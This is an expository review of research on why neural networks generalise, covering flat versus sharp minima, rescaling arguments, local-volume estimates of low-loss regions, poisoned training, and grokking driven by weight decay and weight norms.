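| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 | 0.5 |

The solution at (10, 0.1) is 50 times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), although no input could tell them apart.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that a minimum can be made sharper without changing the network's outputs in networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the weights going into a layer of ReLU neurons by a positive number α, and dividing the weights coming out by α, leaves every output the same. At any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, they could make its largest eigenvalue as large as they liked by choosing α.

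They also considered Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a solution where the loss stays roughly constant. For ReLU networks, this volume is infinite at every minimum where no layer is all zeros. Rescaling multiplies the volume of a small low-loss region by α^(n₁−n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers, so if the layers differ in size, the volume can grow without limit. If they are the same size, rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping copies of the region, all connected through low-loss weights. Measuring the region's prior probability instead of its volume avoids this problem, because a Gaussian prior gives very large weights almost no probability.

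The precision argument is less affected by this rescaling than the curvature measures are. With a tolerated loss of 0.005, each weight at (1, 1) can be wrong by 0.1. At (10, 0.1), a can be wrong by 1 and b by only 0.01. So b needs 3.3 more bits and a needs 3.3 fewer, which leaves the total unchanged. Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a change of coordinates can alter flatness, but does not alter the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions when it is applied to both.

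### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The natural reply is to measure sharpness by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, a 10% error in either weight raises the loss by 0.005 at every point of the solution set. *ASAM* (2021) introduced this measure, called adaptive sharpness. Rescaling cannot change it, and the paper links this invariance to a stronger correlation with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance.

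But many measures are invariant, and they can rank solutions in opposite orders. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this in a linear model where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. If the perturbations are scaled suitably and the inputs satisfy a simplifying assumption, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. The coefficients (2,0,0,0) score 2 on both measures, while (1,1,1,1) scores 4 on the average-case measure and 1 on the worst-case measure. The right measure depends on the task, as did the right choice between the two rules in the three-weight example. The average-case measure is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it uses all of them about equally.

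Another way to deal with rescaling is to ask how flat it can make a solution. Among the points where ab = c, the curvature a² + b² can be arbitrarily large but never falls below 2|c|. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) compare these lower limits for solutions that generalise well and solutions that don't. They study two-layer networks with ReLU or similar activations and at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. The inputs are Gaussian, there are as many examples as input dimensions, and the correct label depends on only a few directions in the input.

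For ReLU, they identify a class of bad solutions whose hidden neurons point in the wrong directions, and prove that no rescaling can bring their trace below roughly √n times the minimum over all solutions. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, up to constants and logarithms. Every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises if the target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, the labels contain little noise, and the network can approximate the target well. This links flatness to generalisation, but it does not rank two solutions whose traces are both well above the minimum, which is the comparison people usually want to make between trained networks.

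Whether flat solutions generalise also depends on the data. Wen, Li and Ma (*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, 2023) found settings for two-layer ReLU networks where flatness provably implies generalisation, and others where some of the flattest solutions do not generalise. Schliserman and colleagues constructed a smooth convex problem in which a perfectly flat minimum has a high true risk and a sharp minimum generalises optimally. Vardhan and colleagues reply that these counterexamples need special discrete data. Schliserman and colleagues' construction, for instance, needs a coordinate that is zero in every training example, which doesn't happen with Gaussian inputs. The training loss is flat along the weights on that coordinate, as it is for the weights on MNIST's black corner pixels.

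### Rare solutions in dense regions

In very simple networks, statistical physicists have worked out the geometry exactly enough to locate the flat regions. In *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) analysed a single neuron with N weights, each +1 or −1, that must correctly label αN random patterns as +1 or −1. For large N, solutions exist only when α is below about 0.833.

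The margin κ of a solution is how far the neuron's summed input, divided by √N, lies on the correct side of the decision threshold for the worst training pattern. Flipping one weight changes the margin by at most 2/√N, so the solution still fits after any set of fewer than κ√N/2 flips. For N = 10,000 and κ = 0.4, that is up to 19 flips.

Nearly all solutions have margins close to zero, and a typical one is isolated, differing from the nearest other solution in a fixed fraction of the N weights. High-margin solutions are exponentially rarer, but they lie closer together, and each is surrounded by exponentially many lower-margin solutions. Almost every weight setting very close to a high-margin solution is also a solution. These neighbourhoods merge into wide, dense regions, and simple learning algorithms tend to end up there even though isolated solutions vastly outnumber the solutions in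 these regions. As α grows, the dense regions break up and eventually disappear.

That calculation uses random labels, so there is no rule to learn and generalisation cannot be measured. Baldassi and colleagues cite earlier work finding that, in networks that learn from a teacher, wide flat regions generalise almost optimally, while the far more numerous narrow minima generalise poorly. If larger networks behave the same way, flat solutions could generalise well while a typical random solution does not. That would fit Pakman and colleagues' finding that gradient training beats random solutions in networks with binary weights, although they did not measure flatness.

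Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020), in *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, studied a structured task in which one neuron separates two overlapping clouds of points. They measured flatness by the share of nearby weight settings with a similarly low number of training errors. This measure does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. The share rose as they moved towards the classifier with the lowest possible true risk. They advise caution in extending the result to deep networks, because their training loss is convex and a deep network's is not.

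### Does flatness predict test accuracy?

Early experiments on real networks supported the conjecture. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data and converged to sharper minima. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across many small image networks. But Dziugaite and colleagues objected that year that averaging results across networks can hide cases where a measure fails.

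The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could also explain such correlations. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, the distance grows and training cannot settle there. With η = 0.1 in the two-weight network, a small displacement from (1, 1) shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, while one from (10, 0.1) grows about ninefold. A large learning rate therefore rules out sharp solutions. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise in SGD adds to this effect because it is strongest in the directions of high curvature and helps the weights escape from sharp minima. The review adds that SGD can favour sharp minima instead when the noise in the labels is uneven. Sharpness may thus reflect how a network was trained, and correlate with test accuracy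 only when that training method happens to improve accuracy.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher test error, and −1 if it always has the lower. If the conjecture is right, this correlation should be clearly positive.

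| Networks compared | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2% | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, adapted to ImageNet | No useful relation on ordinary photographs; consistently negative on sketches and other unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, trained on the same task with different random seeds | At most 0.04 |
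| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 with one version of the measure, −0.36 with another |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 |

The ImageNet networks had not necessarily fitted their training data, so they may not have been near a minimum. The CIFAR-10 comparison avoids this problem because it includes only networks with at most 1% training error. Among the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups that shared the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but not between groups. Sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose. We would expect this pattern if sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Flat solutions did not reliably generalise well, so the results also count against the weaker claim that flatness is sufficient but not necessary.

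Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, found a case where the relationship between flatness and generalisation depends on the activation function. They fitted networks to eight points from each of 20 wavy curves, starting from initial weights that led to either smooth or erratic curves between the points. With ReLU activations, the smooth solutions were flatter, with an average Hessian trace of about 31,000 against 134,000 for the erratic ones. With Gaussian activations, which respond most strongly to inputs near zero, the smooth solutions were sharper, at about 59,000 against 40,000.

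In the ReLU networks, the reported average trace is smaller than the average largest eigenvalue. This is impossible at an exact minimum, so either training had not reached one or the estimates are rough. Smoothness is also only a stand-in for accuracy on new data. The experiment still shows that solutions which interpolate better need not have lower curvature.

### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims to lower the worst training loss within distance r of the current weights. Finding the exact worst point is expensive, so each training step uses an approximation:

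1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance r uphill along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient at the new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from step 3.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often improves generalisation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times under each of six conditions, using the same ten starting points and orders of examples for every condition. They measured sharpness in two ways that are robust to layer-by-layer rescaling. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how much the loss changes when all the weights grow together. Relative flatness combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions.

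| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

SAM raised test accuracy by 7.4 points over plain training and ended at a sharper solution on both measures. The plain networks were the flattest and the least accurate. Weight decay roughly doubled sharpness with almost no effect on accuracy, so greater sharpness does not in itself improve accuracy. One exception was TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where SAM on its own raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly reduced sharpness.

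Part of this pattern may come from confidence. The usual classification loss falls towards zero as a network becomes more certain of the right training answers, and so does its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that even adaptive sharpness keeps shrinking for this reason after the training error has reached zero. The plain networks were badly overconfident on test images, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 18.6 points, compared with 1.4 for augmentation and SAM together. The augmented networks had also not quite fitted the training set. The hundredfold differences in the table may therefore reflect confidence more than the shape of the solution set, but a measure that confidence can change so easily is a poor guide to generalisation.

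In a smaller experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, so differences in accuracy can't explain why the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. Random labels made the solutions much sharper still and generally lowered test accuracy. Sharpness in this task seems to increase with how tightly the decision boundary has to fit the points. The fit can be tight because the network memorises noise or because the correct boundary is itself tight.

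### Correlation and cause

SAM changes more than flatness, so its success does not prove that flatness causes generalisation. Wen and colleagues found settings in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet algorithms that minimise sharpness still find solutions that generalise well, so something else about the path those algorithms take must be responsible. Schliserman and colleagues proved that SAM converges to a sharp minimum in some smooth convex problems, and that in some it reaches a high true risk where ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally.

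Raw curvature cannot be what makes a solution generalise, because rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing any prediction. A measure of sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling could still be a cause, and the obvious test is to keep sharpness high during training and see whether the network generalises worse. Han and colleagues tried this in 2025 with networks that show grokking, or delayed generalisation, by adding a term to the loss that favoured sharper solutions. The networks stayed in the memorising phase for longer, and Han and colleagues concluded that flatness is necessary for generalisation.

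Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in the intervention. To save computation, Han and colleagues had used an upper bound on relative flatness instead of the exact value. Adding the same set of numbers to every class's weights in the last layer raises all the class scores equally and leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can make the bound arbitrarily large. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted one of each pair so that its bound was 100 times as large, and gave both a single training step with the added term. In every pair, the two networks' predictions no longer matched. In small networks trained on subtraction, they disagreed on 15% to 21% of answers after the step. With a corrected bound, the predictions in each pair did not diverge.

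The shifts were deliberately extreme, and in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks the redundant part inflated the bound by only 10% to 12% at the start of training. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the original term lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the term and made the planned changes to the optimiser. The term clearly harms generalisation, but it also pushes the network towards different functions, so reduced flatness may not be the cause. Opazo's runs with the exact measure did not settle whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. Flatness and generalisation are correlated in some networks and tasks, but no experiment has yet changed flatness while holding constant everything else that might affect generalisation.

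## How large is the region around a generalising solution?

Curvature describes the loss only very close to a solution. The chance that a random draw from the prior lands near a solution depends on the solution's local volume, which is the size of the whole low-loss region around it. The volume hypothesis is about the total share of solutions that generalise, across all regions, so it does not determine whether any one generalising solution sits in a large or small region.

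### Measuring a region with random directions

Nobody can trace the outline of a region in a hundred thousand dimensions, but it is easy to find how far the region extends in one direction. Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this to estimate the volume:

1. Start at the trained weights and choose a direction at random.
2. Move along it until the training loss crosses a cutoff, and record the distance r.
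3. Repeat for many directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
4. Multiply the average by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

The power n appears because doubling every length multiplies an area by 2² and a volume in n dimensions by 2ⁿ. Small differences in width therefore make enormous differences in volume when n is large. In a network with 270,000 weights, making every radius 9% longer multiplies the volume by about 10^10,000.

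The same power makes the average hard to estimate. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and 499 of 500 sampled directions give r = 1 while the last gives r = 1.1. Since 1.1^1000 is about 2.5 × 10^41, that one direction supplies practically the whole average, and the sample probably missed longer ones. Missing them can make the estimate far too small. For example, if half of an ellipsoid's 1,000 semi-axes have length 1 and the other half length 100, its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But its radius in a random direction is only about 1.4, because a random direction mixes all the axes and the short ones limit it. A typical direction therefore gives a volume about 850 orders of magnitude too small, and using the longest of 3,000 directions would probably reduce that error by only a few dozen orders of magnitude.

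The volume estimate is nearly always too low. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that the probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m. The estimate is thus a reliable lower limit, but Scherlis and Belrose expect it to be too low by millions of orders of magnitude for real networks. Comparing these lower limits could also rank two regions wrongly if one is more elongated.

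The method also measures only the part of the region that straight lines from the solution can reach without leaving it. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the region where ab is within 0.2 of 1 extends endlessly along the curve ab = 1 and has infinite area. The part reachable by straight lines from a solution has an area of only 0.68, according to a formula in Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. This area is the same at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), although the curvature differs by a factor of 50. Local volume is therefore less sensitive to rescaling than curvature is, at least here, where the two layers have equal numbers of weights.

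A solution's position within its region can also distort the estimate. In a ball of radius 1, every line from the centre to the edge has length 1, but in many dimensions a typical line to the edge from a point four-fifths of the way out has length 0.6. With 1,000 weights, a volume estimate based on that typical length would be about 222 orders of magnitude too small.

### From volume to probability

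Scherlis and Belrose handle infinite regions by measuring probability instead of ordinary volume. They take the distribution from which the weights are drawn before training, usually a Gaussian centred at zero, and add up its density along each line out to the boundary. A line that never reaches the boundary, such as one that changes only the weights on an unused pixel, therefore contributes a finite amount.

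The result is the probability p that a random draw from the prior lands in the region, and the PAC-Bayes bound includes this p as ln(1/p). Unlike volume, p also depends on where the region lies. It is lower for a region far from the origin than for one of the same shape and size nearby.

Scherlis and Belrose also improve their estimates with importance sampling, which draws informative directions more often and then corrects for the bias this introduces. They multiply a random unit vector u by a matrix P that stretches it towards flat directions, giving v = Pu. They then measure the radius along v and divide that direction's contribution by |v|ⁿ to remove the bias. P has determinant 1, so the stretching does not change volumes. For an ellipsoid and a perfectly matched P, any one direction gives the exact volume. For large networks, they built P from the running averages of squared gradients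 that Adam, a common training method, already stores. This raised the estimates by far more than extra random directions could have.

Most of Scherlis and Belrose's measurements use a stricter boundary than low loss, requiring the network's output probabilities to stay close to those of the original network, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the probability of drawing such a network at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits normally used to store one. Either the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the Gaussian, or the estimate is still much too low, or both. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how accurate their estimates are.

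### Solutions trained to fail

Comparing good and bad solutions to the same training data requires some bad ones, which ordinary training rarely finds. Huang and colleagues produced them by "poisoning" the loss. They minimised

(1 − β) × (loss on the training examples) + β × (loss that rewards wrong answers on extra examples),

where β sets the strength of the poison. A large network can drive both terms to zero, and then it fits the clean training data perfectly while misclassifying much of everything else.

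On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, both the ordinary and the poisoned ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. Huang and colleagues measured the regions with a loss cutoff of 0.1 and 3,000 random directions, and found that the volumes around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around poisoned ones. Raising β lowered both test accuracy and volume. According to Huang and colleagues, a poisoned network's decision boundaries run very close to the training points and leave many of them on small "islands", so a slight change in the weights changes how the network classifies them.

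Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a network of 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, with or without importance sampling. But its volume was larger for much of training, and fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images began to deteriorate sharply. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, and they suggest that the poison at first only slowed learning. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so comparisons are informative only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

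Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to 6,000 clean images from MNIST and to 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Adding only about 3% noticeably reduced the volume of the region around the solution, though in a few CIFAR-10 runs with such small additions the volume increased.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, used a different estimator to measure how much low-loss volume remains at each distance from a solution. Sampling directions uniformly at random can miss most of this volume, so they moved their samples gradually towards low loss. For a single neuron, theory predicts this volume when the number of weights is very large. Their estimates approached that prediction as they increased the number of weights from 40 to 320.

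They then trained small networks to separate odd from even digits in 512 MNIST images, with up to half of the labels flipped at random. The more labels they flipped, the more sharply the volume contracted just outside the solution. At the highest noise levels, the volume grew again somewhat further out, which a single number for the whole region would not show. Flipping labels changes the loss landscape, so this experiment compares solutions to different datasets. It supports the idea that irregular labels force a network into a tight fit, but does not rank good and bad solutions to the same dataset.

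The poisoning experiments also have a confound. A poisoned network's region could be small because the network generalises badly or because it had to fit extra examples. Adding extra examples with correct labels instead would control for the second possibility.

### More data, better solutions, smaller regions

Fan and colleagues ran this control by training networks on increasingly large subsets of a dataset, then measuring the region around each network using only the loss on the smallest subset. All the networks fit that subset, so training on it alone might have found any of them. They used 500 random directions per network and a loss cutoff of 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much lower. To limit the effects of rescaling, they made each random step proportional to the size of the weights in the layer or filter it altered.

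On MNIST, networks trained on 60 images averaged 67.5% test accuracy, and those trained on all 60,000 averaged 97.7%. In the loss landscape of the 60 images, the more accurate networks occupied smaller regions. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the shortest, average and longest radii were all smaller for the more accurate networks, so a few directions with unusually long radii do not explain the difference.

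The extra examples alone can therefore shrink a region, even when they improve generalisation. But Fan and colleagues found that mislabelled examples shrank it much more than the same number of correct ones. In the landscape of a small dataset, the order from largest to smallest region is roughly this:

| Training data | Fits the small dataset? | Test accuracy | Local volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small dataset alone | Yes | Moderate | Largest |
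| The small dataset and more correct examples | Yes | Highest | Smaller |
| The small dataset and as many mislabelled examples | Yes | Lowest | Smallest |

The regions around good solutions can thus be larger than those around deliberately bad ones without being the largest. A prior that favours large regions would help rule out the poisoned solutions, but would also favour the 67.5% solution over the 97.7% one. Favouring small regions would be worse, since most of them seem to generalise badly.

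A likely reason is that a network trained on 60 images can have boundaries as far as possible from those images, while one trained on 60,000 must have them where the classes really meet, which may be close to some of the 60. Huang and colleagues built an extreme case by moving concentric rings of two colours so close together that the correct circular boundary had almost no margin. SGD then found boundaries around individual points of one colour instead of the circle.

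The measurements could also mean that the better networks lie near the edge of a large region, where lines to the boundary are shorter, rather than in a separate small one. These two cases are hard to distinguish by measuring along random directions.

Fan and colleagues also measured each network in the landscape of its own training set. On the image datasets, the longest radius followed a power law in the number of training examples D,

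r_max ∝ D^α,

over three orders of magnitude. The exponent α is negative, so the regions shrink as data are added.

| Data and network | α | Test accuracy with all the data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 75.5% | 23.0% |
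| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 88.2% | 63.9% |

For the fully connected MNIST network, 1,000 times more data reduces the region's radius to about 28% of its original length. The network has about 235,000 weights, so the region's volume falls by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent α depends heavily on the method. For the same network, it is −0.26 with a cutoff of 0.01, and −0.09 if the random steps are not matched to the size of the weights. The evidence that the region shrinks regularly with more data is stronger than the evidence for any particular value of α.

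Training on 60,000 images still ends in one of these smaller regions because the additional images rule out the larger regions. For example, the network trained on 60 images has a loss above the cutoff when measured on all 60,000, so it no longer counts as a solution. Among the networks that Fan and colleagues measured on the image datasets, training always ended in the largest region that remained.

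Among networks trained on the same data, those in larger regions tended to have better test accuracy. Small batches and SAM both led to larger regions and somewhat higher accuracy than the alternatives, although Mason-Williams and colleagues had found SAM's solutions sharper by other measures. When networks differed only in their random initialisation, the relationship between region size and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

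Local volume has also done poorly as a practical predictor. The research group EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their method, trained networks with different activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, on modular addition. The ReLU and GELU networks had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks went on to generalise. EleutherAI later tested whether local volume could detect models deliberately trained to behave badly, and whether it could detect unusual inputs. Other methods did better at both, and the group has no plans to take the approach further.

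### Many small regions against one large one

Fan and colleagues found that two tasks did not follow the pattern seen in the image datasets: separating points arranged in spirals (the swiss roll task) and arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to zero at 97. With enough training data in these tasks, the region around the trained network sometimes had a smaller volume than the regions around networks trained on still more data. There was also no sign of a power law. The differences in volume were about as large as those between random seeds, so they may be noise.

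Fan and colleagues suggest that training could still favour solutions with more volume, because the relevant volume is the total across all similar solutions. Suppose that a network with 1,000 weights has one low-loss region of radius 1 and many of radius 0.9. Each small region has about 10^46 times less volume than the large one, so it takes about 10^46 of them to match it. That many regions is plausible in high dimensions, since 153 independent two-way choices already give more than 10^46 combinations. Reordering the hidden neurons does not explain the extra small regions, because it normally produces as many copies of the large region as of each small one.

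Pakman and colleagues make the same distinction. They define the volume hypothesis by the total volume of weights that generalise, not by the size of individual low-loss regions. This distinction may also reconcile two findings about grokking. In Fan and colleagues' modular arithmetic networks, local volume shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while test accuracy rose sharply. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that generalising states fill more volume in total, and *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes them as statistically favoured. Both findings can be true if the generalising regions are small but very numerous.

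This explanation is only a possibility so far, because Fan and colleagues did not count the regions. Without a count, it could fit almost any measured local volume, so it is weak evidence for the volume hypothesis.

Physicists have counted the solutions for a single neuron with binary weights, and in this case total volume does not predict where training ends up. Isolated solutions are the most numerous, as *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks* (2017) notes, but simple learning algorithms tend to find solutions in the dense regions.

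Scherlis and Belrose give an identity that separates the two influences. For any two sets of solutions A and B,

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (prior probability of A / prior probability of B) × (training's average preference for A / its average preference for B),

where the preference at a point is how much more often training ends there than a draw from the prior would. If training had no preference among solutions that fit equally well, the second ratio would be 1 and the prior would decide everything. For the binary neuron, the first ratio overwhelmingly favours the isolated solutions, and the second is large enough to reverse it.

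## Do generalising solutions have small weights?

Training methods favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, and their best-studied bias is towards small weights. Weight decay explicitly penalises large weights, and many optimisers have a related bias without it. If small-norm solutions generalise, then generalising solutions can be found in the part of the solution set nearest the origin.

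### Why small weights might help

Small weights limit how sharply a function can vary. For a linear model with weights w, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖,

so a model with ‖w‖ = 2 cannot change its output by more than 0.2 between two inputs that are 0.1 apart. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies distances by at most the norm of its weights, and the ReLU itself never increases a distance. The steepest slope is therefore at most the product of the layers' norms. If the squared weights of L layers add up to S, this product is at most (S/L)^(L/2). A two-layer network with S = 8 can have a slope of 4, and one with S = 2 can't exceed 1.

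A network with large weights can compute a steep function, but it doesn't have to. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = abx computes the same function at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

In classification, small weights are equivalent to a large margin. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Suppose some w classifies every training example correctly, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. The distance from example xᵢ to the decision boundary is yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖, and the margin γ is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying w by a positive number changes neither the predictions nor the margin, so we can pick the scale at which the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is exactly 1. Then

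γ = 1/‖w‖,

and the smallest weights that satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example give the largest margin. An input can move by any distance less than γ from a training example without changing class.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) uses the same equivalence for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms are an example. The normalised margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ)/‖w‖^L, and maximising it is equivalent to finding the smallest weights for which yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

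### Grokking as movement along the solution set

Much of the evidence about small weights comes from grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues first described in 2022. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 97, using 20% of the 9,409 possible pairs as training data. The network got every training pair right by step 1,000, but its test accuracy did not reach 99% until step 33,000.

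Two papers from 2025 explain the delay as a slow movement along the solution set: Musat's and Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. Both replace the small steps of gradient descent with a continuous path, along which the weights move at the rate

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss and λ is the strength of the weight decay. For very small λ, training goes as follows:

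1. The decay term is negligible at first, so the weights follow the path they would take without it and reach the solution set.
2. Close to the set, the gradient of the loss is almost at right angles to it. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. The loss therefore holds the weights near the set without pushing them along it.
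3. Weight decay pulls the weights towards the origin. The loss cancels the part of this pull that would take them off the set, and the rest moves them along it in the direction that lowers the norm fastest.
4. The speed of this drift is proportional to λ, so it takes a time of order 1/λ. It ends where no small movement along the set would lower the norm any further.

Musat's smallest example is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on the single fact that 1 + 1 = 2. It starts at (−1, 1). The gradient of the loss always points along (1, 1), so it cannot change the difference between the two weights, and the model first moves to (0, 2), the nearest point where w₁ + w₂ = 2. Weight decay then shrinks the difference, and the weights slide along the line as

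(1 − e^(−λt), 1 + e^(−λt)).

The weights end very close to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. If the test inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the expected squared test error during the slide is 2e^(−2λt). This error halves every 35 units of time with λ = 0.01 and every 347 with λ = 0.001. Fitting the training example takes one or two units in both cases.

The general proof by Boursier and colleagues assumes a smooth loss, a training path that stays bounded without weight decay, and a smooth solution set, with the loss's curvature bounded away from zero at right angles to the set. Musat's assumes squared error, a smooth network that can fit the data exactly, and at least as many weights as training outputs. Both results hold in the limit as λ approaches zero, and neither covers ReLU networks. They also don't guarantee the smallest norm on the whole solution set, since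 the drift can stop at a point where the norm is only locally smallest. Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem describes only how optimisation moves the weights. Whether the test error falls along the way depends on the task.

The norm fell in their experiments. One task was to complete a 20-by-20 table of rank three from half of its entries, using a product of two matrices that could represent any rank up to ten. The training error vanished quickly while the test error stayed high. The norm then fell, all but three of the product's singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions) shrank towards zero, and the product ended at the true table. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, which the theory does not cover, behaved the same way when learning a curve from ten points. By time 1 it fitted the points with an erratic curve, and by about time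 100,000 it had moved to a solution with a much smaller norm, close to the true curve.

Musat's simulation of addition modulo 37 isolates the effect of the norm more cleanly. It recomputed the second layer at every step so that the network always fitted the training data exactly, and changed the first layer only to reduce the total norm. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. During this time the network arranged the numbers on circles, which lets it add them by adding angles. Reducing the norm was therefore enough to find this Fourier solution, which networks that grok modular addition in ordinary training usually find too.

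### How closely generalisation follows the norm

Manir and Rupa conclude that weight decay is the main control on grokking, and that both too little and too much prevent it. In one comparison, none of five four-layer networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.002, while all five in a second group did with 0.0005. But the second group was also twice as wide and trained at three times the learning rate, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the Fourier structure.

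Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. At the end of training, they measured the norm of the weights in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged, which is the part that should shrink under the two-phase account. Across nine configurations with three runs each, this norm averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that grokked and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised. One rule that only memorised was feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random matrices. Its updates are not gradients of the loss, so they need not be at right angles to the solution set and can keep weight in directions where weight decay would otherwise remove it.

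Within a single learning rule, however, the same norm did not predict which networks would grok, so the norm may reflect the learning rule, as sharpness may reflect the learning rate. Sager and colleagues also found that solutions with nearly equal norms can lie far apart. When they gave each neuron's gradient the same size, the computation spread from the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons to 254. The network still used the Fourier solution and its total norm changed by only a few per cent, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

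The benefit of smaller weights can be slight on photographs. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, weight decay on its own had almost no effect on accuracy.

### Networks that generalise while their norm grows

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that generalising solutions need not have small norms. They trained transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107 with Adam and no weight decay. The weight norm rose continuously, and the networks still generalised.

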